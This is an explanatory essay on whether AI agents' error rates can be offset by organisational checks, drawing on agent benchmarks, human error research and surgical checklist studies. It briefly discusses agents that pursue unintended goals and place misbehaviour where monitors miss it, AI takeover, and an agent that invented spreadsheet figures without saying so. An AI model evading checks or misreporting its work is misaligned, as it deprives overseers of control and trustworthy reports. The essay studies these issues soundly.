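# Reliability as a property of sociotechnical systems rather than of individual AI models

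## The claim that reliability belongs to the system

A sociotechnical system is a set of people, machines, procedures and institutions that together produce an outcome, such as a hospital, an airline or a firm's accounts department. The people in these systems constantly make mistakes, yet much of the work the systems produce is dependable. Safety engineers and organisation theorists commonly attribute this to the arrangements around the individual, such as second readers, checklists, spare equipment, restricted permissions, records, and consequences for carelessness. Some researchers and software engineers now apply this explanation to AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as browsers, code or databases to carry out a task over many steps. If it holds for agents, an organisation could get dependable work from a model that makes mistakes, without waiting for an infallible one.

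### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently and predictably the system does what its users require under real conditions, and whether its failures stay within bounds. A model that solves a hard programming task on one attempt in three is capable of the task but not reliable at it.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts. Consistency means that repeated runs of the same task end the same way. Robustness means that small changes in wording or surroundings do not change the result. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence tracks its actual success. Safety here means only that failures are limited in severity.

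Their measure of consistency can distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. They run an agent several times on each task, take the share p of runs that succeed, and compute (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at the task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time. Agent A solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 on every run and fails the same 40, so it scores 1. Agent B has a 60% chance of solving each of the 100 tasks, so it scores 0.04. An employer who knows which tasks Agent A fails can avoid giving it those tasks, but this won't work with Agent B, which could fail at any of them.

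The older, stricter engineering definition of reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that to use this definition, an engineer needs an agreed idea of what counts as failure, a known mix of demands on the system and a bounded set of operating conditions. General-purpose agents come with none of these. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, and it may meet web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance. An organisation can supply some of what is missing by giving the agent a fixed job with defined inputs and a written standard for the output, which suggests that reliability depends on more than the model.

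### Components and the systems around them

Engineers have long applied the word "reliability" to both whole systems and their parts. Under the standard definition, quoted in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025), "a system or component" is reliable if it does a required job for a set time in specified conditions. A system's reliability can differ greatly from that of its components.

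Suppose an accountant makes 1,000 entries and gets 50 of them wrong, an error rate of 5%. An auditor then checks every entry, with a catch rate (the share of real errors a check detects) of 80% and a false alarm rate (the share of correct work a check wrongly rejects) of 2%. The auditor finds and corrects 40 of the 50 errors, but also sends back 19 of the 950 correct entries, which wastes time. Ten errors remain, so the audited books have an error rate of 1%, although the accountant is no more accurate than before. Anyone who asks how reliable "the accounts" are therefore has to say whether they mean the accountant's draft or the audited books.

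A system can also be less reliable than its components. Ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, with no check between them, will all succeed only about 60% of the time. The mechanism that combines the components can fail too. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) model software built from several cooperating agents and include the rule that merges the agents' answers as a possible source of failure. In their view, extra agents give "a more defensible reliability claim, not automatically a more reliable system".

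Researchers can test which part of a system a given kind of reliability depends on, at least in a toy world. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) describes a simulated settlement in which a central ledger checks every attempted act against the state of the world and accepts or rejects it. The researchers left the ledger unchanged but altered the inhabitants, replacing their whole decision-making with a language model in one set of runs and planting a false report among inhabitants who trusted its source in another. Productivity varied widely, and the false report led to roughly nine hundred futile acts in each run where inhabitants trusted the source. But the ledger rejected all 5,455 attempts that the report prompted, and the rules against invalid acts and duplicate work held under every change the researchers made to the inhabitants.

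They also kept the inhabitants fixed and changed the institution. Adding a single rule about how the settlement's tribunal tracked its evidence cut false accusations from 44 to 4 in 107 cases. These results come from one designed world with a handful of runs per condition, and its ledger had access to the true state of everything, an advantage few real auditors have. Still, they suggest that an all-or-nothing answer is wrong, because some properties changed with the worker and others with the institution.

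### The argument in four premises

Organisational scaffolding is the set of checks, roles, records and sanctions that an organisation places around a worker. It differs from an agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, memory and instructions, although AI researchers often call the harness a "scaffold". A barrier is anything that stops an error from becoming harm, such as a permission limit, a test, a backup or an approval.

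1. Individual people err often.
2. Human work is dependable anyway, mainly because of organisational scaffolding.
3. The scaffolding works through features that do not require a human worker.
4. People can build it around AI agents at acceptable cost and speed.

Conclusion: an AI model's own error rate is not a lasting barrier to its use.

Few people would dispute the first premise, although the rate and kind of error matter to the rest of the argument. The second premise depends on the word "mainly". Training and pride in the work also keep errors down, and people catch many of their own slips before a colleague sees them. If most of the dependability comes from the workers themselves, an organisation that replaces a worker with a machine loses most of it.

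Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, gives perhaps the clearest statement of the second and third premises together. Waites argues that human institutions get reliable collective behaviour from structure: auditors verify statements that other people prepared, and peer reviewers judge manuscripts without knowing who wrote them. Waites adds that software can enforce some of this structure more strictly than an office can. A reviewer told not to find out the author's name may look it up anyway, but an agent cannot read a document its software gives it no access to, whatever its instructions say. Waites built a document-writing system in which one agent drafts, another checks the draft against its sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. The checking agent classed 52% of drafts as containing fabrication. This figure does not measure the share of fabrications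 caught, which would require an independent count of those that got through. Waites presents the results as observations from a working system, not as a controlled experiment.

The third premise looks weaker for other parts of the scaffolding. Dismissal, professional disgrace and prosecution work on people because people have careers and reputations to lose. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) want engineers to borrow from organisation science, but only the principles they call machine-compatible. They point out that contracts and the balance of risk and reward shape an employee's incentives, whereas a reward function shapes an agent's. Agents also keep to their assigned roles inconsistently over long exchanges, which standard theories of organisation do not allow for. If they are right, a firm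 that organised its agents exactly as it organises its employees would be copying some structures that have no effect on agents.

The fourth premise is about cost, which depends on the model's error rate. If a worker gets 300 entries in 1,000 wrong, the same auditor misses 60 of the errors. To get down to the earlier 10, the auditor would need to catch nearly 97% of errors, or the firm would need another check that finds five in six of those the auditor misses. So even if the argument is sound, a worse model needs more checking, and at some error rate the checking costs more than the work is worth.

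Easier checking would help, and the obvious way to get it is to use more AI. But if the worker and the checker run on the same model, one blind spot may cause both to fail. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate components fail together. Rabanser and colleagues note that language-model agents often share training data and fail in correlated ways. A panel of nine such agents might provide no more information than two or three independent voters, so its effective number of votes would be two or three. Human checkers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

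### Where the dispute comes from

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will transform the economy over decades, partly because of what they call the "capability-reliability gap". They compare AlphaZero, which taught itself chess within hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. Both improve by trying, collecting data and trying again, but the process took more than two decades for cars because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round. They see the same gap as a major barrier to useful agents, since even a wrong travel booking costs too much for developers to simply let agents learn from live mistakes. In slides with the same title, Narayanan lists "capability v reliability" among the speed limits between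 a new model and a product people can use.

People are unreliable too, but one participant in *Reliability is way more important than people realized*, an online forum discussion, argues that jobs have grown up around human weaknesses, "making mistakes less fatal". Another points to a selection effect, in which the jobs that exist are the ones people can do reliably, so any comparison on those jobs favors people. Neither offers data. Barriers that developed around human mistakes may also be in the wrong places to stop an agent's mistakes, which is a reason not to apply the argument hastily. Another explanation in the same discussion is that people are better than current models at detecting and correcting their own errors. Someone who accepts this explanation has reason to doubt the second premise and would expect the remedy to come from better models.

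Engineers who deploy agents make the case in more practical terms, usually citing pilots and surgeons. They advise a team whose agent works most of the time in tests to ask what approval step or escalation path would make the present model good enough, rather than shelve the project until the next model.

Narayanan and Kapoor also support such barriers. Their essay lists several, including audits, redundancy, fail-safes that return a system to a safe state, reversible actions and the rule of "least privilege", under which each worker or program gets only the access its task requires. They see only a very limited role for leaving safety decisions to the model's own alignment or for having a human approve every action. They expect a human who must approve everything either to start approving actions without scrutiny or to lose out to a less careful competitor. In later work with Rabanser, they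 credit human review with the wide adoption of AI coding assistants despite the assistants' imperfect reliability. They judge that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

The disagreement is mostly about the fourth premise. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in Asterisk, Narayanan grants that AI can learn to handle unusual cases without programmers writing a rule for each. But Narayanan thinks this learning will often have to happen inside real organisations doing real tasks, which determines how fast it can proceed. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI timelines, asks whether skills learned where data is plentiful might transfer to places where it is scarce, which would make much of the slow local learning unnecessary.

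### Why forecasters care

Forecasts of slow diffusion (the spread of a technology into actual use across firms and institutions) and forecasts of fast AI takeover both depend on assumptions about reliability. The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which AI systems accelerate AI research and soon become superintelligent. In their reply, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", because many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI systems and better design cannot remove them.

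The system view of reliability does not settle how quickly firms will adopt AI. If it is correct, firms can use today's error-prone models now, which removes one reason to expect delay. But they would have to build the scaffolding, and slow forecasters expect that kind of reorganisation to take decades. Reliability also matters for takeover risk, because an AI system trying to seize power would have to complete a long series of steps without a fatal mistake. Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap* therefore treats reliability as one determinant of whether AI could disempower people. The unreliability of single models is less reassuring if agents can catch one another's mistakes, since they could do so in a harmful project as well as in a useful one.

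### Accident and deliberate misbehaviour

The four premises concern accidental error, in which the worker fails at the task without choosing where the failure occurs. Deliberate misbehaviour differs in that an agent pursues a goal its developers or users did not intend, and it may take the checks into account when choosing its actions. The two overlap in practice, and an observer who sees only a deleted database may be unable to tell which of them caused it.

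In the accountant example, the auditor's 80% catch rate applies to honest slips, which occur in easy and hard entries alike. An embezzler who knows how the auditor works will put the false entries among the 20% that the auditor misses, so the same audit could catch almost none of them.

Rabanser and colleagues carefully separate reliability from alignment. They measure behaviour under natural variation and incidental faults, leave out adversarial attacks, and warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals at odds with the user's intent. Greater reliability would make such an agent more dangerous. Waites, by contrast, treats unreliable and misaligned components as if the same remedy worked for both, though the fabricated drafts give no evidence about an agent that is trying to get past its reviewers. Narayanan and Kapoor define accidents and misalignment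 separately but expect many of the same defences to work against both. Their case for AI control is separate from their labour-market argument, which rests on the speed of diffusion, so a reader can accept the labour-market argument and reject the case for control.

Some barriers stop both mistakes and deliberate evasion. A payment system that blocks any transfer above a set limit does so whatever the motive, provided the limit covers every route by which money can leave. Checks that work by detecting mistakes are weaker against evasion. Marsden and colleagues state that they did not test their ledger against a capable agent searching for a way around it. To test that, experimenters would have to give the agent a reason to evade the checks and enough knowledge of them to try.

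## How often people err, and how AI agents compare

A driver may misjudge a gap or drift out of lane every few miles and still go fifty years without a serious crash. People who disagree about human reliability often have the same mistakes in mind but measure their rate in different units. Testing the first premise, that individual people err often, therefore requires specifying a unit.

### What an error rate counts

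Safety engineers usually count errors per opportunity. *Quantifying Human Error Probability (HEP)*, a guide to the practice, defines human error probability as the chance that a person makes an error when performing a given task. Analysts can also count errors per finished product, such as a flight or a report, or count only errors that lead to harm.

Even when people get few formulas wrong, most of their spreadsheets can contain an error. Raymond Panko, a researcher at the University of Hawaii, collected experiments and audits in which people made mistakes in roughly 1% to 5% of formulas. He also reported that auditors found errors in 88% of 113 spreadsheets that organisations were using. At an error rate of 1% per formula, a spreadsheet with 200 formulas has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. Neither of Panko's figures measures how many of the errors cost money.

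A study of medication errors that Kenneth Barker and colleagues published in 2002 gives all three kinds of rate. Observers at 36 American hospitals and nursing facilities watched staff give 3,216 doses and compared each dose with the prescription. They found errors in 19% of the doses. The most common error was giving the drug at the wrong time, and the researchers judged only 7% of the errors potentially harmful, or about 1.3% of all doses. At that rate, a hospital that gives 3,000 doses a day would make about 40 potentially harmful errors daily. Because the observers watched staff directly, the count did not depend on nurses noticing and reporting their own mistakes.

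### Estimating errors that nobody has counted

Human reliability analysis is a family of methods for estimating error rates in tasks that engineers cannot observe often enough to measure, such as an operator's response to an emergency in a nuclear plant. The best-known early method is THERP, the technique for human error rate prediction, which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out for the American nuclear regulator in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. An analyst divides a job into small steps, looks up the probability of an error at each step in a table, and combines the probabilities. The 1983 edition puts the chance of skipping an item in a long written procedure at about 3 in 1,000, provided the operator ticks off items as they are completed.

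A quicker method, HEART (human error assessment and reduction technique), starts from nine general types of task. Its nominal error probability is 0.55 for a totally unfamiliar task done at speed, 0.16 for a complex task that needs a high level of understanding and skill, and 0.02 for a routine, well-practised one. For a completely familiar task, done by a motivated expert who has time to correct mistakes, it is 0.0004. The analyst then adjusts the nominal figure N for conditions that make errors more likely:

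HEP = N × [(E₁ − 1) × P₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1) × P₂ + 1] × …

Each E is the largest factor by which a condition can multiply the error rate, and each P is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how fully the condition applies. For example, a routine task might have N = 0.02. A shortage of time to notice and correct errors has a maximum effect of 11, and if the analyst sets P at 0.3, it multiplies the error rate by 4. Inexperience has a maximum effect of 3, and with P at 0.5 it multiplies the rate by 2. Together, the two conditions raise the estimate for the same task from 2% to 16%.

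Estimates of human error mix measurement with opinion. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission draws its error data from plant records, simulator sessions, laboratory experiments and expert judgement. It has acknowledged that the methods make different assumptions and often produce different results. The estimates are more useful for comparing two ways of doing a job than for predicting how many errors a particular crew will make. They share the premise, stated in HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, that any task has some probability of failure, even under the best achievable conditions.

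Airlines have better data, because observers ride in the cockpit. Robert Helmreich, a psychologist at the University of Texas, reported in 2000 that these observers recorded an average of two errors per flight, most of which had no consequences. Their definition of error was broad and included deliberate departures from procedure. Pilots may also take more care than usual when observed. Even so, two errors per flight is a high rate for an industry with so few fatal crashes.

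### One fatal error in ten billion decisions

*Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 post on the online forum LessWrong, argues against the first premise. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal error in ten billion decisions. For pilots, the post assumes 100 chances per flight to crash the plane. Before the pandemic there were about 40 million commercial flights a year and only a handful of fatal crashes, so pilots would make a fatal mistake about once in a billion chances. The best deep learning systems of the time produced a bad output about once in 30,000 tries. The post concludes that people are many orders of magnitude more reliable and that this explains why self-driving cars had lagged so far behind other kinds of AI.

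The post offers these as rough estimates, and its conclusion would hold even if any of them were off by a factor of ten or a hundred. But the comparison uses different kinds of failure, since it counts only deaths for the driver and any wrong output for the machine. One of the replies notes that accuracy at classifying things is not the same as accuracy at avoiding catastrophe, and that a driver who does not understand what lies ahead can slow down.

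Other replies dispute what the tiny figure measures. Several commenters point out that a driver can correct most wrong decisions with the next one. Another partly credits the engineers who spent a century making roads and vehicles more forgiving. A further reply observes that surgery used to be much deadlier and became safer as people improved the tools, procedures and training, so the low death rate is not inherent in surgeons. Another commenter raises the selection effect from the previous section, that existing tasks are mostly ones people can do reliably.

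One calculation can combine these replies. Suppose a driver makes 100 decisions per mile and gets one in 1,000 wrong, which is one wrong decision every ten miles. The driver corrects 99% of these in time. Of the rest, 99% cause no crash, because another driver brakes, the lane is empty or the road has a wide shoulder. That leaves one crash per 100,000 miles, which is the rough rate a commenter gives under another forum post, *AI demands unprecedented reliability*. Of these crashes, one in 1,000 kills someone.

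| Stage | Share that reaches this stage | Number per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | | 10,000,000,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Wrong decisions the driver does not correct in time | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| Crashes | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| Deaths | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |

The intermediate shares are invented, but they connect a driver who errs every ten miles to the post's figure of one death in ten billion decisions. The post's figure is therefore compatible with the first premise. It measures the combined result of drivers, their corrections, other drivers, the roads and the cars. The driver's own error rate in this example is ten million times higher.

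The shares can be multiplied only if each one is measured on the cases that reach that stage. Drunk drivers, for example, make more wrong decisions and are slower to correct them, so an analyst who applied sober drivers' correction rate to everyone would underestimate deaths.

One defender of the post argues that if people are reliable only within a framework of knowledge and trained procedures, and AI systems cannot use that framework, then people are still the more reliable workers and employers should keep them. The calculation does not refute this argument. The driver's own corrections are also part of the framework, and in the example they remove 99 of every 100 wrong decisions. A replacement that made the same number of wrong decisions but corrected only half of them would kill 50 times as many people on the same roads.

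### How consistently AI agents succeed

The most detailed measurements of agents come from Rabanser and colleagues, who divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. An earlier audit had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26.

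Each model attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, so that any remaining variation came from other sources. To measure robustness, they reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and changed details such as field names and date formats. To measure predictability, they asked the agent after each task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model checked the transcripts for violations such as unauthorised changes or incorrect refunds.

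Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely noticeable on GAIA, which allows a much wider range of actions. Agents handled broken tools and altered formats well, yet some lost accuracy when the researchers only reworded the instructions. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less consistent. Recent models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

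The results on confidence matter most to someone deciding which work to check. Calibration, or how closely an agent's reported confidence matches its success rate, has improved noticeably. Discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence separates the tasks it gets right from those it gets wrong, has stagnated or worsened on GAIA. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds at 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a reviewer find the failures.

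"Small improvement" can mislead, because the overall score leaves little room for a large one. The score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, which the researchers designed to be as independent of accuracy as possible. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, the least accurate agent succeeds at 16.7% of tasks but still has a reliability score of 0.69, partly because an agent that nearly always fails is consistent. The most accurate agent succeeds at 80.0% and scores 0.85. Robustness is above 0.8 for all 15 agents. The six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate, so reliability has followed accuracy more closely than a flat trend line suggests. The evidence better supports the narrower finding that agents that can do a task often do not succeed every time, and that progress on this has been slow.

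The dashboard also shows how easily such measurements can go wrong. An early version of the consistency formula scored a task zero unless all five runs agreed, a mistake that outside readers spotted. The team also found that agents could get the answers to GAIA questions from a file in their working directory or from copies on the web. The final results correct both problems.

Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that their study covers only two sets of tasks, relies on a language model to judge safety, and uses a single harness for each benchmark. The choice of harness can greatly affect results. On HAL, a general leaderboard from the same Princeton University group, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on a third benchmark after the team switched it to a harness built on Claude Code. The study also has no human baseline. Without people doing the same 26 airline tasks five times each, a consistency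 score of 0.85 cannot show whether an agent is more or less consistent than a clerk.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

In late November 2026 the dashboard's newest models were still GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which the laboratories have since replaced. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested their successors differently. They wrote 136 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and made three close variants of each to form families of four. Each model answered every question six times, without tools. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often it would get 16 in a row right, four for each question in a family.

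The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They got all 16 answers right for an average of 86% of families, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Some drop is inevitable because one wrong answer fails the whole family. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would pass only 61% of families. The actual figure is much higher because the failures are concentrated on certain questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got at least one of four attempts right on 97.9% of questions and all four right on 97.5%, so its attempts at a given question were almost always all right or all wrong.

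This makes GPT-6.2 Astra resemble Agent A from the previous section, which always fails the same tasks, but an employer would struggle to find out which ones. Kelly and colleagues report that a model's failure on one question only weakly predicts failure on other questions in the same family. For the 12 best models, in most families with any failure, the model failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. A tester who tried three versions of a task and found no errors could easily miss a failure on the fourth.

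Reliability also depends on how much computing a customer pays for. When the researchers set Gemini 4 Carbon to reason briefly, it passed 63.1% of families instead of 80.5%. Extra reasoning helped greatly with arithmetic and symbols but hardly at all with pictures.

### People and AI on the same tasks

Kelly and colleagues had four people each make one attempt at the original question in every family, with pen and paper and no time limit. The researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four people solved, which raised human accuracy from 80.3% to 90.8%. On a single try, the best models still did better than a typical person, even though this selection favored people and at least one of an earlier group of models had failed each original question.

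The 86% figure has no human counterpart. If a person with 90.8% accuracy made slips independently, they would get four questions in a row right only 68% of the time. Real slips probably cluster in some people and some questions, which would raise the 68% figure. But nobody has shown that people would pass the repeated test more often than the models do, and the human scores give some reason to doubt it.

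People were clearly better than AI agents at longer office work, at least in 2025. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave the same 16 tasks to 48 freelance professionals and four agents. The tasks included analysing data, writing reports and designing a company web page. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the professionals'. One agent could not read scanned bills, so it invented plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Skilled workers often checked intermediate results and reread the instructions partway through a long task. Some agents also checked their output, but often only to confirm that a file existed or was not empty.

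The agents in that comparison are now several generations old, so the size of the gap is out of date. The price difference may have lasted longer. The professionals charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the two agents whose costs the researchers could estimate cost $0.94 and $2.39. An employer could therefore spend more than $20 per task checking and correcting an agent's work before the total matched what a professional charged.

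### Do people hold up better on long tasks?

If people are better at noticing and correcting their own mistakes, the difference should be largest on long tasks, where an uncorrected mistake has more time to spoil the result. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at the research organisation METR, ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The researchers found that the longest tasks a model could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those it could complete half the time. This was an early sign that users who need dependable work can rely on models only for much shorter tasks.

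The philosopher Toby Ord used these data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) to propose that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. People's success rates seemed to fall more slowly as tasks got longer. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. If their risk of failure had been constant, their success rate would have halved with each additional hour and a half and fallen below 1% for 12-hour tasks, but the actual rate was still above 20%. One natural explanation is that people recover from their errors.

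Ord no longer assumes a constant failure rate for agents, because later analyses suggested that their risk of failure also declines as a task goes on, though less steeply than for people. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that we cannot tell from such curves whether the risk falls within individual tasks, for either agents or people. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant risk that halves the success rate every hour, and the other half have a constant risk that halves it every ten hours. Overall, 28% of attempts fail in the first hour. In the tenth hour, only 7% of the surviving attempts fail, because almost all of them are on easy tasks. The risk appears to fall, even though it is constant within every task and no one has recovered from a mistake. A mix of easy and hard tasks could also explain the slow decline in the human curve.

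Zhao gave two open models a short and a long version of the same problem. The opening steps were identical, but the long version had twice as many steps in total. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the opening steps of the long version. Longer lists of material in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. An agent's error rate per step can therefore change with the length of the task, so an engineer cannot measure it on short tasks and multiply it up to predict errors on long ones. A firm that divides a long job into short ones may get fewer errors per step from the same model. The experiments used a simple artificial task and did not include people, so they do not show whether length affects human workers less.

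### Where the mistakes fall

Two workers with equal error rates can still need different checks. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2025) argue that this is true of people and AI. They describe human errors as clustered and fairly easy to anticipate. People go wrong at the edges of their knowledge or when they are tired or distracted, and someone who makes mistakes in calculus will often admit to not knowing the subject. A language model, they argue, makes errors at seemingly random times across all subjects, and states wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

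The argument dates from January 2025, and later evidence supports only part of it. AI errors do cluster, but in different places from human errors. Kelly and colleagues classified the wrong answers of 18 models and found that 73% were failures of visual perception, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects. People scored lowest on mathematics and reasoning, at 76% and 77%, and highest on pictures, at 84%. Models had the reverse order, from 98% on mathematics down to 83% on pictures. The percentages are not directly comparable because the two groups of questions were not identical, but the reversal also appeared in narrower categories. A manager who judges a task's difficulty by personal experience would often misjudge where a model needs supervision.

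In other settings people and models make much the same mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short puzzles about everyday events. In one puzzle, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Both people and models often failed to conclude that the soup gets colder. People averaged 71%, and small changes in wording that caused people to make mistakes tended to have the same effect on models. Participants in a second group tended to repeat their errors when they later got the same questions again, so inattention does not explain the errors. However, the most accurate models resembled people less closely. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%, but its answers predicted human answers less well than those of a model that scored 61%.

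*The Shared Word* (2026), a test with Dutch word puzzles, found a similar overlap among stronger performers. When the best human participant and two strong OpenAI models answered wrongly, their answers usually fitted one or two of the clues but not the rest. The person left a line blank when no answer seemed good enough, so a checker could see exactly where to look. The models instead mostly kept going over the same candidates until they reached their text limit.

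Models sometimes express doubt when they are wrong, but how often varies by developer. Kelly and colleagues found hedging in 39% of the failed answers they examined from Anthropic's models, 14% of Google's and 7% of OpenAI's. They did not count hedging in correct answers, so these figures don't show whether it is a useful warning of error. In 40% of the failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, and a reviewer who looks only for absurd answers would miss most of these.

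Some checks designed for people depend more than others on how people make mistakes. When hospital staff count the instruments after an operation, the count reveals a missing clamp no matter who left it behind. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make more mistakes after doing one task for too long, but rotation has no obvious use for software that does not tire. Spot checks fall in between, because an auditor with limited time has to guess where the errors are.

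Suppose the auditor from the previous section can examine only 200 of the accountant's 1,000 entries and chooses the 200 most difficult. The accountant made 50 errors, 40 of them in those entries, and the auditor catches 80% of those 40, or 32. Suppose an agent does the same work and also makes 50 errors, but spreads them evenly. Only ten are in the difficult entries, and the auditor catches eight. The error rate and the auditor's skill are unchanged, but the number of errors left in the books rises from 18 to 42.

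The auditor could do better by learning where this agent goes wrong. If most of its errors come from misread receipts, for example, the auditor should examine the entries that came from scanned images, however simple they look. Schneier and Sanders suggest also asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, which few employees would tolerate. This works best on errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Unless the new wording happens to avoid the problem, it would help less with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which tends to repeat a wrong answer when asked the same question again.

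## What checklists and review do for human work

The second premise is that human work is dependable mainly because of organisational scaffolding. Researchers cannot test this directly, because no hospital would agree to remove supervision or sterile procedure for a study. Instead, they add one more check to an organisation that already has many and measure what changes. Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, and it is more mixed than the popularity of checklists suggests.

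### Which errors each check can stop

Skilled people sometimes forget to do a step they know well. The risk is greatest when the work can go on without the step. A surgeon can make an incision whether or not the patient has had an antibiotic, so the team may not notice the omission until an infection appears days later. A checklist guards against this by making the team stop and ask whether the step has been done. It can't correct poor surgical technique or a wrong diagnosis.

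A second person can catch slips that the first misses. A nurse who misreads 0.5 ml as 5 ml may misread it again when rechecking, because the nurse now expects to see a 5. A colleague who works out the dose from the prescription does not share that expectation unless the nurse first asks, "Five millilitres, all right?"

Separation of duties splits a transaction so that nobody can complete it alone. One clerk enters an invoice, another approves the payment, and someone else compares the payments with the bank statement. This exposes honest mistakes and means that a thief needs an accomplice. At Barings, a British bank, Nick Leeson ran both trading and settlement in the Singapore office, so he could hide losing trades from the people who should have found them. The losses reached £827 million and the bank collapsed in 1995. Separation works less well when people collude. The Association of Certified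 Fraud Examiners has found in its surveys of fraud cases that median losses are several times higher when three or more people take part than when one person acts alone.

Incident reporting is meant to keep errors from being repeated. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The American government then set up a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, that shares such warnings across the industry. Such systems depend on people filing reports, and in hospitals many events go unreported. In 2012 government inspectors estimated that American hospitals' reporting systems captured only 14% of the events in which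 care harmed Medicare patients.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity, known allergies, recent antibiotics and a count of needles, sponges and instruments. Team members also introduce themselves by name and role.

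*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients who had operations before eight hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had them afterwards. The hospitals ranged from ones in Seattle and London to a rural district hospital in Tanzania. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with any major complication, including death, fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

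The study had no control group, but the researchers argue that general trends were unlikely to produce so large a change in under a year. The results held whether or not a data collector was in the operating room, although staff may still have taken more care because they knew about the study.

Haynes and colleagues call the mechanism unclear, and their figures for individual hospitals support this. They tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting the sponges. At one hospital, staff completed all six for 94% of patients before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. That improvement must have come from something other than the six steps, such as better communication, or from chance. At another hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, while wound infections fell from 20.5% to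 3.6%. The likely explanation is that staff there had often left out a treatment that works, and the checklist reminded them to give it.

A much larger test came when Ontario told hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after it at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

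The checklist may still have reduced deaths, but probably by less than the near-halving in the eight-hospital study. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. If the fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real and due to the checklist, the checklist saved about 64 lives in three months.

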